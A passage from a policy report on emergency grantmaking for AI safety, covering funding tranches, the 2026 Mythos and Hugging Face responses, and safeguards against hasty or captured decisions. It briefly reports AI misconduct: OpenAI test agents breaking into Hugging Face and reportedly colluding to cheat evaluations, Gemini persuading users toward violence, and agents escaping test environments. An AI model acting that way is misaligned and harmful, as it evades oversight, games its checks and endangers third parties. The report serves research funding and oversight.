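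Researchers can also agree on test protocols in advance. They could do this for the study in the earlier example, which needed about 160 people to test whether a new model helps novices with dangerous laboratory tasks. The team could obtain ethical approval, choose the tasks, recruit volunteers and decide what result would count as alarming before it knows which model it will test. Like REMAP-CAP's designers, it could also agree on when it would warn the authorities before publishing. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, a review of pandemic measures, recommends "sleeper" studies of this kind because the evidence on those measures was so weak.

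The main risk is that the protocol goes out of date. An influenza trial protocol can sit unused for several years because influenza patients don't change much, but AI models may master a set of test tasks within months, or their developers may train them on the published questions. Staff would need to check an AI protocol every few months instead of every year and keep some questions secret.

Computing credits let a team start before it has negotiated with a cloud company. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), for example, offers up to $50,000 in credits on its model-training service, Tinker, for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Credits of this size suit an early replication, but a team can spend them only on the provider's own service, and a company can end its offer at any time. A funder should therefore also hold an account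 with a general cloud provider that it can open to grantees the same day.

Model access agreements are the hardest to obtain, but they may save the most time for a team that is otherwise ready. The funder, the developer and a few research teams could agree in quiet times on these points:

- which researchers may use an unreleased model, and under what security
- how many days after an incident the developer must provide access and logs
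- whether researchers get a version without the usual safeguards
- how long the developer may delay publication, and what it may remove

A developer may promise access, then find reasons to refuse it after an embarrassing incident. The agreement should therefore let researchers say publicly that they asked for access and didn't get it. Some developers will refuse to sign, so the funder should plan research on their models that needs only the released versions.

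### Paying for growth in tranches

With a much larger award, the recipient may instead be unable to spend the money well. Resolution, a non-profit founded in June 2026 to work on alignment, faced this risk when it received $160 million from Coefficient Giving a few weeks later. It plans to combine mathematical theory with experiments and to automate much of the work with AI. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive calling the award "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet".

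According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant took six weeks to go from first conversation to confirmation. The money comes in two tranches, which are paid under different conditions. Resolution gets $108 million as a base, and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs.

These conditions make sense for a new organisation, because nobody could have known in June how many good researchers Resolution would hire or how much computing power they would need. Resolution might have had to apply again just as it was growing if Coefficient Giving had approved only $108 million, but an unconditional promise of all $160 million might have led it to hire weaker researchers or hold money that other groups could have used. The conditional tranche lets Resolution plan for growth, and Coefficient Giving can keep the money if that growth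 doesn't happen.

If a hiring condition counts heads, the organisation has a reason to hire quickly and badly. A better condition would be that an outside researcher thinks the new staff are as strong as the founding team. A condition about computing power should likewise refer to planned experiments, because almost any team can use up its chips. Resolution's announcement doesn't give the exact tests. The tranches here are meant to match the money to the organisation's growth, though tranches can also help a funder stop bad projects.

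The same design works for emergency grants, with smaller sums and shorter waits. A funder could approve $2 million in one decision, pay $500,000 immediately and release the rest once the team signs its model access agreement and names its staff. The team can then make job offers, knowing how much it will get if it meets the conditions. Requiring a second application for the rest would delay those offers by weeks.

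### How much new money the field could use

The inflow model in *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) estimates how quickly the AI safety field could absorb new wealth. It starts from spending of $0.22 billion in 2025 and assumes that donors will be ready to give $6.84 billion in 2028, about 31 times as much. In the model, the field can responsibly spend only $0.92 billion of this in 2028, 4.2 times the 2025 level. Unspent money builds up to roughly $20 billion by the end of 2032, and the field can use the full yearly amount only from 2033.

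The 31-fold rise depends heavily on the starting figure, which is less than Coefficient Giving alone committed in 2025. The model counts only "strict" AI safety, which may explain some of the gap. Compared with Manifund's rough estimate of $1.85 billion for 2026, giving $6.84 billion would be less than a fourfold rise. The $0.92 billion that the field could use in 2028 under the model would be about half that estimate.

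The source of the money is also uncertain. The main result includes only the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders, and assumes both can turn much of their wealth into cash in 2028. Anthropic has since listed its shares, so some of the money could arrive sooner, though a fall in the share price would reduce the amount. The model also depends on what share of their wealth these donors give away and how much of that goes to AI safety. PierreChuzeville calls it a scenario, not a forecast, and invites readers to challenge the assumptions.

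How quickly the field becomes able to use more money matters more than any of these. The model's figures imply that absorptive capacity grows by about 49% a year after 2028. If it doubled every year instead, the field could use the full $6.84 billion by 2031, while at 25% a year that would take until 2037. Nobody has good evidence for choosing between these rates. Commitments are a poor guide because a foundation can promise $160 million in six weeks to an organisation that will take years to spend it. Automating research with AI could greatly speed up the growth of absorptive capacity, since a small team could then spend more on computing power without hiring.

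The model treats the field as one pool, so it can't show whether a particular emergency grant will be useful. A $10 million response is small next to $0.92 billion, but it would pay 50 researchers for six months if each costs $400,000 a year, including salary and computing power. The funder would have to find 50 people who understand the event and can leave their current work, and after the Hugging Face breach there may not have been that many who had studied how AI agents coordinate. In that case, the funder should spend what the available teams can use and return the rest to the reserve.

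## What was funded after the AI security shocks of 2026

After two AI security shocks in 2026, companies and foundations promised more than a billion dollars in support. Most of it was credits for using the companies' own AI models free or at a discount. New grants, which can pay for salaries as well as computing, made up a far smaller part. Some of the most useful work needed no new award, because researchers who already had funding switched to the new problem.

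### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It launched Project Glasswing the same day so that defenders could use the model before attackers had anything as good. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, which anyone may use and inspect and which volunteers often maintain.

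| Date in 2026 | Support | Form | Who could get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March, before the announcement | $12.5 million from AI and software companies | Cash | Two open-source security initiatives at the Linux Foundation |
| 7 April | Up to $100 million from Anthropic | Credits | The partners and more than 40 other organisations |
| 7 April | $4 million from Anthropic | Cash | The same two initiatives ($2.5 million) and the Apache Software Foundation ($1.5 million) |
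| 2 June | Use of the model for about 150 more organisations | Access | Mostly providers of critical infrastructure, in more than 15 countries |
| By 30 June | $301,600 from Founders Pledge | Cash | Future Matters, to coordinate other organisations |
| 21 August | $35 million from Anthropic | Credits | Organisations that help open-source maintainers |

Many partners had already been using Mythos for several weeks when Anthropic announced it on 7 April, so their funding delay, counted from that date, was negative. Anthropic could start before the public knew there was a problem because it had discovered the capability, owned the tool and chose most of the users. Outside funders had no such head start, and the Founders Pledge grant came up to 12 weeks after the announcement.

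The results also came quickly, but finding flaws outpaced fixing them. By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and expected to confirm nearly 3,900 serious flaws in them. It had reported 530 to the maintainers, who had fixed 75. The number of known fixes was low partly because maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and some fixes go unannounced. But even three times as many fixes would have left most of the reported flaws unfixed. Maintainers were also overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

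The shortage of people to fix flaws was no surprise. Maintainers were already receiving far more reports than before when Linux Foundation (2026) announced the March grants, and the foundation warned in *Introducing Project Glasswing* that a wave of AI-found flaws on top of this could be catastrophic. Yet only $4 million of Anthropic's April support was cash. That is about $1,000 for each of the 3,900 flaws, or little more than a day of a skilled engineer's time. Adding the March grants raises it to about $4,200. Credits can help because the model can write a fix, but a maintainer still has to check and release it. By contrast, companies using an Anthropic tool on their own code fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they didn't depend on volunteers.

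In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised to shift its support steadily from finding flaws to fixing them. The $35 million Defender Advantage Fund followed 13 weeks after the May update. According to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the fund pays for fixing flaws in widely used projects and for automating that work, starting with a few large pilot grants. The grants are again credits, so they don't pay anyone's wages. In April, a funder with a few million dollars could probably have done the most good by paying people to fix open-source software.

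### Separate responses to one model

AI safety and policy organisations also had to respond to Mythos, and mostly did so separately. According to Founders Pledge, dozens of them each tracked the release, decided whether to get involved and produced their own response, which led to duplicated effort, missed opportunities and contradictory public messages. A Founders Pledge grant pays Future Matters, a non-profit in Berlin, to run standing groups through which about 130 organisations share information and plan together. Future Matters took over two of these groups from organisations that couldn't keep them going.

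Founders Pledge was explaining its own grant, and it did not say how much work was duplicated. The grant comes to $2,320 per organisation, which is about three days' work for someone who costs $200,000 a year. If better coordination saves each organisation that much work, the grant pays for itself. But meetings take time, and organisations that plan together may all make the same mistake.

In June, the Linux Foundation launched Akrites with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others. Its members share one security response team and one process for reporting flaws, so maintainers should have fewer channels to deal with.

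### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The investigation and the funding that followed took about two months.

| Date | What happened | Source of support |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Coefficient Giving awards Redwood Research $36 million | Ordinary grant, before the breach |
| Probably late July 2026 | METR and Redwood start investigating | Existing staff, with OpenAI credits |
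| 26 August | OpenAI and the investigators publish separate reports | |
| 3 September | OpenAI commits $1 billion to cyber defenders | Subsidised access, training and support |
| September | Coefficient Giving announces more than $70 million for Redwood | New grant over two years |
| 30 September | METR's president testifies to the US Senate | |

One of the investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the investigation began a week before OpenAI's talk at Black Hat, a security conference usually held in early August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates both OpenAI's report and the investigators' report to 26 August. The investigators' 91-page report covered the agents' activity up to 13 July, so the public had an independent account just over six weeks after the last events it described.

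The extra cost was small. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that the investigators used about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits and, following their own policy, took no payment from the company. If ten researchers worked on it for five weeks at $300,000 a year each, their time cost about $290,000. The total would then be roughly $700,000, less than a thousandth of what OpenAI promised defenders eight days later.

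An emergency grant could easily have covered $700,000, but the work also needed a team, which Redwood already had because of earlier funding. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving told Smith that this capacity "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support", and that government AI institutes had struggled to keep staff. Berger's foundation funded Redwood, so he has an interest in saying so, but his explanation fits the dates, since the researchers could start before any funder could have run a call for proposals.

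OpenAI chose who would investigate its own failure, so there was no call for proposals. After the report came out, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on the breach, similar risks across the industry and how to anticipate further incidents.

### OpenAI's Daybreak commitment

Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for giving approved defenders its cyber models. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), the $1 billion covers subsidised access along with training, technical help and partnerships. It is meant first for American organisations with small security budgets, such as water utilities, electricity grid operators, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. (The OpenAI Foundation had pledged a separate $1 billion in grants in March, as Beaty (2026) reported in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the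 jobs*.)

OpenAI wants defenders to use the support within six months, by early March 2027. That may be difficult. If it were shared among the 2,000 organisations and workspaces Daybreak had already approved, each would have to use an average of $500,000 worth. Shared among 10,000 smaller organisations, it would come to $100,000 each. A small water utility may also have nobody free to act on the findings.

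The size of the subsidy also matters. A week after the commitment, OpenAI offered every verified government body its basic Daybreak access at half the commercial price. If the whole $1 billion took this form, defenders would have to spend $1 billion of their own to use it up. Earlier, after attacks on US water systems, OpenAI had offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits and technical help. It says teams wrote and tested fixes while the water systems kept running.

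Organisations can apply online, but OpenAI says on its form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, that applying guarantees neither funding nor a particular timeline. OpenAI first extended Daybreak abroad on 23 September, when it offered it to the Ukrainian government to protect civilian infrastructure. This is evidence that the offer is spreading, but not of how many flaws defenders have fixed with Daybreak.

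It is also unclear how much the breach influenced the commitment. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) connects the commitment to the scrutiny that OpenAI had faced since July. OpenAI explained it by saying that AI-enabled attacks would become far more common within months. The company also released a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, on the same day and was preparing to list its shares. Any of these could have been a sufficient reason for the commitment.

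### Grants timed to a known date

Some urgent needs are known years ahead. In 2024, EU law set 2 August 2026 as the date when the EU AI Office, which oversees the most advanced models sold in Europe, was due to gain its enforcement powers. Founders Pledge judged that the office had the authority to test models for manipulation but not the capacity, so it directed $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research, two non-profits already developing such tests for the office.

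In similar earlier work, FAR.AI tested Google's Gemini and found that it would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused the same request when someone made it directly. Google then built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Apart was running a six-month task force to give the office usable measurements before its powers began.

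A funder that knows the date in advance can work backwards from it. If the research takes six months, a funder whose process takes 36 weeks would have had to start by late May 2025 to finish on time. One with a ten-week process could have started in late November, and one with a four-week process in early January 2026. But a team that designed its tests in 2025 would have designed them for weaker models. The team could reduce this problem by hiring and agreeing on methods early, then choosing the test questions in the last few months.

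Fixed review dates can also delay funding. According to *Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*, the fund's managers generally review grants every quarter but may pay outside those dates when a promising grant is time-sensitive. Without that exception, a proposal that just missed a review could wait 13 weeks, half the length of Apart's task force.

The grants to FAR.AI and Apart made up 60% of the $1.16 million that the fund directed in the first half of 2026. The rest went to Future Matters, a shared format for test results ($63,000), and a British think tank defending the country's AI safety institutions ($100,000). Founders Pledge published its account before 2 August, so the account is evidence that the grants were well timed, but not of whether the office had the tests it needed.

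### Defence and alignment research compared

The experts who drew up research priorities that summer wanted money for both defence and alignment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls for tools that favour defenders and faster ways to fix flaws. It also calls for tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and for ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI.

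The balance between the two after the shocks depends on what one counts:

| | Software defence | Alignment and other AI safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Company credits and similar support | About $1.1 billion promised, mostly Daybreak | About $400,000, for the Hugging Face investigation |
| New grants after the shock | $4 million | More than $70 million over two years |
| Grants made before the shock | $12.5 million | $36 million |

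At face value, defence received about 16 times as much as alignment research, but in new grants alone, alignment research received more than 17 times as much as defence. The OpenAI figure includes some training and technical help, which took staff time, but OpenAI hasn't separated these from the discounts.

Credits also cost a company less than their face value. If supplying a dollar's worth of model use costs 40 cents, the $1.1 billion in credits would cost the companies about $450 million, and less if defenders don't use them all. That is still more than six times the new money for Redwood. Daybreak pays only for stronger defences, though the breach was at least as good a reason to fund research on controlling AI agents.

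The table leaves out alignment grants that funders were making anyway, such as the Alignment Project's 60 awards. The new $70 million grant to Redwood may also have been made without the breach. Coefficient Giving had already more than doubled its AI safety commitments between 2024 and 2025, before either shock. It attributes its faster giving in 2026 mainly to shorter forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive and to the new donors it expects. If Redwood would have received the money anyway, the shocks led to almost no new grants for alignment research.

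Two shocks are too few to show how funders usually respond. Both concerned cybersecurity, where companies had a product they could give away at once and engineers knew what to do with a flaw after finding it. If an AI model turned out to be dangerously good at biology, or a widely used safety test stopped working, companies might have no product to offer. The response would then depend much more on grants, and these cases don't show how quickly grants would arrive.

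The Redwood case is also weaker evidence for funding teams in advance than it looks. Redwood is visible because OpenAI called on it. A fair estimate of the cost of readiness would include funded teams that were never needed in an emergency, though most of them presumably still did useful research.

These timelines also don't show whether faster money led to better results, because nobody has compared similar projects with and without it. Anthropic could make that comparison with the Defender Advantage Fund by recording how quickly maintainers fix flaws in the projects it supports and in similar projects it narrowly turns down.

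### Project Tailwind

In September, Coefficient Giving also launched a call for people to found new AI safety organisations. Its *Project Tailwind* argues that AI lacks the safety institutions that other dangerous industries have, such as aviation's incident investigators and finance's independent auditors, and attributes this to a shortage of founders. To find founders, Coefficient Giving is using talent scouts and paying a bounty for successful referrals.

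According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, founders can get grants of $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, or $2 million to $20 million to launch an organisation over 18 to 36 months. Teams with a strong record can ask for $20 million to more than $200 million. The foundation asks promising candidates for a proposal and then invites them to a short pitch meeting, but especially strong candidates go straight to the meeting. It aims to decide quickly and pay soon afterwards, but does not commit to a specific number of days.

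Some of these rules would suit an emergency. A founder doesn't need a legal entity to receive one of the smaller grants, and can ask for more money as soon as the work is going well. Applicants can instead propose a new team inside an existing organisation if that would suit them better. But the foundation warns that it may not answer every submission, that it automatically filters out proposals its systems judge to be AI-written, and that it may close the call if too many arrive. A burst of applications after an alarming incident could therefore lead the foundation to close the call when people most wanted to apply.

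The larger limit is the time it takes to build a team. In the earlier example, a new team with nothing arranged needed 18 weeks after the award to start work. On that estimate, a founder who won a Tailwind grant in early December 2026 would begin research in April 2027.

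## Guarding against hasty decisions

New teams take months to start, so most of the money released in the first weeks after a shock will go to researchers who are ready to begin. Many of them will propose whatever they can do fastest. Medical researchers did this during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, and doctors learned very little from much of their work.

### What haste cost in 2020

Bugin and Woodcock, two officials at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), analysed COVID-19 drug trials in 2021. They counted trial arms, the groups of patients who receive the same treatment, and found that only about 5% were randomised and large enough to be informative. (In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the drug.)

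Hutchinson, Klas and colleagues (2022), in *How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials*, reached a less gloomy figure with a different test. They took 500 trials that began in the first half of 2020 and asked whether each one avoided repeating an earlier trial, had a sound design and could recruit patients on schedule. Of the 194 trials they could judge on all three counts, 30% passed. The test was too strict in failing any trial whose patients and doctors knew who was getting the drug, and RECOVERY, the dexamethasone trial, would have failed on those grounds. The test was also lenient, because a trial with far too few patients could pass if it had never planned to have more.

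Early COVID-19 trials were very often too small. A trial needs 2,005 patients in each arm to detect the effect of a drug that cuts a 10% death rate by a quarter, according to *Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations*. Among the randomised trials registered by 3 April 2020, the median planned number of patients was 134.

Researchers ran far more trials of the antimalarial drug hydroxychloroquine than they needed to. Excitement about the drug began in March 2020 with a French study of 36 patients. *RFK Jr. has accused the FDA of suppressing hydroxychloroquine* (Greenfield, 2024) reports that the journal reviewed the paper unusually quickly and that the study left out six patients whose results would have changed its positive conclusion. US prescriptions rose from 1,143 in February to 75,569 in March. By July, a reviewer quoted in Retraction Watch's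 *French hydroxychloroquine study has major methodological shortcomings and is fully irresponsible* (2020) had written that the results "do not justify any conclusion at all". The publisher retracted the paper in December 2024.

Researchers had good reasons to test hydroxychloroquine, which was cheap and had a long safety record. The mistake was to run so many small trials of it. Kouzy, Abi Jaoude and colleagues (2020), in *Characteristics of the Multiplicity of Randomized Clinical Trials for Coronavirus Disease 2019*, found that 143 of the 674 COVID-19 trials on the US register in June 2020 were testing hydroxychloroquine or its relative chloroquine. Those trials accounted for 86% of the planned enrolment in prevention trials run only in the United States.

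Two large trials produced most of the useful evidence on hydroxychloroquine as a COVID-19 treatment. *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19* (Axfors, Schmitt et al., 2021) pooled 26 hydroxychloroquine trials and found that the odds of dying were 11% higher for patients who got the drug. RECOVERY and WHO's Solidarity trial supplied about two-thirds of the patients, and the other 24 trials averaged about 140 each. Both large trials had stopped giving the drug to new patients by 15 June 2020, when the FDA withdrew its emergency authorisation.

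Having many teams study the same question can also produce misleading results. If twenty teams test a useless drug and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 64% chance that at least one will report an effect. Kouzy and colleagues warned that such a result could lead doctors to use an ineffective and possibly dangerous drug.

Companies crowded into quick projects too. Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, explain why with an example. Suppose a vaccine is worth 10 and a treatment 6, and whichever arrives later is worth half as much because the other has reduced the need for it. Society gets 13 if the vaccine comes first and 11 if the treatment does. But the treatment is quicker to develop, and a company with many rivals gains most by being first to finish either one. Higher rewards attract more rivals, which gives each company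 a stronger reason to choose the quick project.

The data fit this account. Vaccines made up 46% of new COVID-19 projects before WHO declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020, and 19% afterwards. New vaccine projects continued at about the same rate while other projects surged. Bryan and colleagues estimate that 74% more companies would have worked on vaccines under the best allocation. Racing explains only a small part of that gap, and in their calculation the gap mostly disappears if companies earn the full social value of their inventions. Even so, they warn that general research subsidies worsen the distortion by attracting more racers. They recommend subsidizing only difficult, valuable projects. An AI safety funder could similarly reserve part of an emergency call for questions that take longer to answer.

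Academics also race for credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied biologists who work out the shapes of proteins, a field with objective measures of quality. Teams finished the most promising structures more than two months sooner than the least promising ones, but the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The pattern was weaker among publicly funded groups that cared less about publishing first, which suggests that competition was the cause. Later teams made up most of the lost quality, but this cost billions of dollars. A funder should therefore expect the sloppiest work on the questions that matter most after a shock. It could reduce the pressure by promising to pay for and publicise a careful result even if another team publishes first.

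### The same mistakes in AI research

After an incident like the Hugging Face breach, twenty teams might each build a small simulation in which AI agents cooperate to break a rule. The first two or three would be useful as replications. The rest would add little unless they changed the model or the setting, and a few would probably get dramatic results by chance. Meanwhile, the slower work of designing a monitor that could catch such agents might go undone.

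A misread benchmark jump could have the same effect as the French study. A model's score on a standard test may leap because the questions leaked into its training data, or because the developer allowed it more attempts than earlier models had. A trigger panel tries to catch such false alarms, but they can also slip through during a real emergency, when dozens of teams build proposals on one surprising number.

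Safety work can also speed up capabilities or spread dangerous methods, and either could leave the world worse off than making no grant. A collection of the tricks that agents have used to escape their test environments would help people who build defences, but somebody could also train a model on it.

### Checks before the first payment

Checking for duplicates takes about half a day. Staff look up what others have funded and call the two or three funders most likely to have received the same proposal. They shouldn't look only for exact copies. Hutchinson and colleagues found that just 4% of the clinical trials they checked repeated an earlier one in every respect, but 82% matched an earlier trial in phase, treatment and type of patient. A better test is to ask what the project would add if every similar project already under way succeeded.

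A public register of funded projects makes this easier. The funder can publish the question, team, amount and end date within a day of each award, so the register doesn't delay funding. For hazardous work, the entry might give only a broad topic and a contact. Somebody with the power to refuse a grant also has to read the register and apply a limit, such as three teams for each finding, and offer the fourth team a different question. The hydroxychloroquine trials were on public registers, and the crowding happened anyway. If the funder wants several similar studies, it can ask the teams to use the same tasks and scoring so that they can pool their results.

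A named dissenter gets one day to read the evidence behind a proposed grant and write half a page on why the funder should refuse it. This catches misread results, and it can take little effort. According to Greenfield, the microbiologist Elisabeth Bik pointed out the missing patients in the hydroxychloroquine study at the time, years before the retraction. In AI, the dissenter would ask how the developer ran the benchmark and whether anybody has repeated it on fresh questions.

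The dissenter should also ask whether an AI company would fund the work anyway. If so, the work may improve products as much as safety. The dissenter should be able to send a proposal to security review but not veto it, since a veto would let one stubborn person block everything. The job should rotate, or the objections will soon become routine.

Security review should be mandatory for hazardous work, and the application form can identify most of it. Applicants would say whether they expect to produce working attack code, instructions for causing harm, a model without its safeguards, or a method that could make models more capable. A "yes" to any of these would send the proposal to a specialist, who could approve it, refuse it or set conditions, such as keeping attack code on isolated computers.

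Britain's experience suggests that a mandatory check can be fast. The regulator that approves health studies there reviewed COVID-19 research in an average of seven days, about 90% less time than normal, according to the Health Research Authority's *Fast-track review service helps COVID-19 research deliver results quickly* (2025). In the earlier example of a $5 million project, a week's delay costs $50,000 and the review cuts the chance of serious harm from 1% to 0.2%. On those figures, the review is worth doing if the harm would cost more than about $6.3 million.

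Random choice can save time. After staff remove the weak and dangerous proposals, they may have twelve good ones and money for six, and ranking them could take days of argument. *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025), from DORA, an initiative to improve research assessment, describes how the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany compared jury selection with a lottery in a programme for risky ideas. The jury chose some projects, and the lottery chose others from the proposals that the jury thought good enough. The two groups had very similar publications, patents and later careers. The lottery also selected more early-career researchers, and the foundation received no complaints from applicants.

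The programme made only 183 grants, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference in quality. Reviewers also still have to read every application before a lottery. The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, introduced a lottery for its small grants in 2022. Applications then rose from roughly 600 a round to more than 1,100, according to the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). If checking a proposal against a threshold takes half as long as ranking it properly, checking 1,100 takes nearly as much work as ranking 600.

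In an AI emergency, a simple random draw could also pick five proposals for the same demonstration. Staff can prevent this by grouping the proposals by research question and drawing one or two from each group.

### Tranches and stop dates

A small first payment limits how much the funder can lose before seeing results. Suppose a team asks for $1 million for a project that would be worth $5 million if it is sound and nothing if it has a fatal flaw, such as a false premise. The chance of a fatal flaw is 30%. The funder can pay everything at once, or pay $200,000 now and decide on the other $800,000 after a check at six weeks. Suppose the check stops 80% of flawed projects but also 5% of sound ones.

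| What happens with two tranches | Chance | Net value, all paid at once | Net value, two tranches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound project continues | 66.5% | $4 million | $4 million |
| Sound project stopped by mistake | 3.5% | $4 million | −$0.2 million |
| Flawed project stopped | 24% | −$1 million | −$0.2 million |
| Flawed project continues | 6% | −$1 million | −$1 million |
| Average | | $2.5 million | $2.545 million |

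Stopping flawed projects saves $192,000 on average, but stopping sound ones by mistake costs $147,000, so the funder gains only $45,000. If projects lose 1% of their value for each week of delay, a two-week gap between payments would cost about $67,000 on average, and paying everything at once would be better. Staff should therefore decide whether to continue funding during the fifth and sixth weeks, while the team is still spending the first payment.

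Staff should also stop a project only for a clear failure. In this example, paying in two tranches is worse than making a single payment if staff mistakenly stop more than about 6.5% of sound projects. If a sound project is worth $2 million instead of $5 million, the gain from using two tranches rises to about $150,000, because mistakenly stopping a project costs less.

Tranches are much more useful when a flawed project could do damage. If each flawed project that ran to completion also caused $1 million of harm on average, and stopping it at six weeks prevented that harm, using two tranches would be worth another $240,000. The release of the second tranche is therefore a good time for the specialist to review hazardous work again.

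A stop date is the day a grant ends unless someone gives written reasons to extend it. It doesn't delay the start of a project, and it helps end work on questions that no longer need answering. Hutchinson and colleagues found 81 trials that were still recruiting after at least twice their planned time. By then, other researchers may have settled a trial's question, as the two large trials did for hydroxychloroquine.

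The funder can also name an event that ends the grant early, such as another team publishing a convincing answer. Researchers who would lose their salaries immediately have a reason to argue that the question is still open, so the funder should promise them a month or two of pay to finish up or move to another question.

### Reviewing fast decisions afterwards

Some mistakes become visible only across many grants, so checks on individual proposals miss them. Technopolis' *Review of UKRI's response to COVID-19*, an independent study of the British funder, found that as the range of research widened, UKRI had no systematic way to decide which topics needed an especially rapid response. In its brief for a follow-up study, UKRI asked whether the value of peer review had outweighed the delays it caused. That study, Technopolis' *Impact evaluation of UKRI's R&I funding response to COVID-19* (2023),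 came out more than three years after UKRI's first pandemic grants.

A funder can test its choices much sooner. It takes a random sample of, say, 20 applications that it funded and 20 that it rejected, and gives all 40 to an ordinary review panel without saying which are which. At six reviewer-hours an application, as before, this takes 240 reviewer-hours. The panel should finish before any results come out, because reviewers who know that a project succeeded are likely to judge its proposal more favorably.

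Panels also disagree with one another, so if the fast process and a panel choose different projects, the cause may be chance rather than haste. The funder can check by giving the same 40 applications to another panel, which brings the total to 480 hours. The fast process probably did worse only if it differs from each panel by more than the panels differ from each other. Forty applications will give a rough answer at best, but it would still be better than the guesses funders now have to use for *q*, the value lost through hurried selection.

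The panels judge decisions only by what the funder could have known at the start. A year or two later, the funder should also compare what the projects produced, as the Volkswagen Foundation did.

### Whether safeguards bring back the delay

Most of the eight safeguards don't have to be finished before the funder pays anyone. If they all did, they would amount to an ordinary grant process. The days in the table are estimates, and the seven-day figure for security review comes from British health research.

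| Safeguard | Mistake it catches | Days before first payment | What can wait until after payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate check | Crowding | Half a day | A second look before the next tranche |
| Named dissenter | Misread evidence, help to capabilities | 1 | Comments on early results |
| Security review, hazardous work only | Spread of dangerous methods | Up to 7 | Review of anything the team wants to publish |
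| Random choice | Long arguments over small differences | None; saves time | Nothing |
| Small first tranche | Flawed projects | 0 | The decision on the rest |
| Stop date | Work that has outlived its question | 0 | Any extension |
| Public register | Duplication by other funders | 0 | The entry itself |
| Slow review of a sample | Faults in the selection process | 0 | All of it |

The dissenter and the person who checks for duplicates can work on the same day, so an ordinary project waits one day. If a project loses 1% of its value each week, that delay loses about 0.14%. A hazardous project waits up to a week, and the other checks can be done during that time. Running all three checks one after another on every proposal would instead add eight and a half days, or about 30%, to a four-week process.

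Staff time is the more serious drawback. For 20 grants, the duplicate check and the dissenter together take 30 working days, which is a lot for a field with so few grantmakers. A funder could drop the dissenter for grants below $50,000, since their size already limits the loss. It should keep the security review for grants of every size, because a cheap project can still produce something dangerous.

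Checks also tend to accumulate, because every embarrassing grant gives someone a reason to add another check. The funder can resist this by recording how many proposals each check stopped or changed. If the dissenter hasn't changed any decisions in 50 grants, the funder should choose a better dissenter or drop the role.

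## Guarding against captured decisions

The checks described so far catch honest mistakes but do much less to stop donors, companies or insiders from capturing decisions. Capture can happen without anyone being dishonest, and an emergency makes it more likely.

### How urgency lets capture in

An emergency grant can be easier to steer than an ordinary one because two people may be able to release it, whereas an ordinary grant goes through several reviewers, a panel and a board. Staff may also have no time to publish their criteria, so rejected applicants can't show that staff applied them unfairly. And when hundreds of applications arrive, staff tend to start with people they know, because a familiar name is the quickest sign of quality they have.

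The order in which staff read applications can cause most of a fund's bias toward people they know. Suppose a fund receives 200 applications over a weekend, 20 of them from people its staff know, and the staff have time to read 40. In both groups, one application in ten deserves money. If staff start with the people they know, they read all 20 and fund two, then read 20 of the other 180 and fund two of those. An applicant they know has a 10% chance of a grant and a stranger has a 1.1% chance, even though staff judge everything they read fairly.

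### Britain's high-priority lane

Something similar happened in Britain in 2020, when hospitals were running short of masks, gowns and gloves. The health department was buying them without competition, as the law allows in an extreme emergency, and more than 15,000 suppliers made offers. Instead of using the web form for offers, many well-connected people wrote to ministers, members of parliament or senior officials, who passed the offers on and then chased the buying team for news. In March a senior health service official decided that the most promising of these offers should go to a separate mailbox. This became the high-priority lane, or VIP lane, which ran until May.

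Baroness Hallett's *Module 5 Report* (2026), from the public inquiry she chairs into the pandemic, gives the fullest account of how referral worked. The lane's staff tried to contact each supplier within 24 hours, and a caseworker then explained what was missing so the supplier could improve its offer. The offer probably also reached the technical checks sooner, and from there it went through the same process as any other. But officials generally stopped treating offers as credible after two weeks, so an offer in the ordinary queue could pass that limit before anyone dealt with it.

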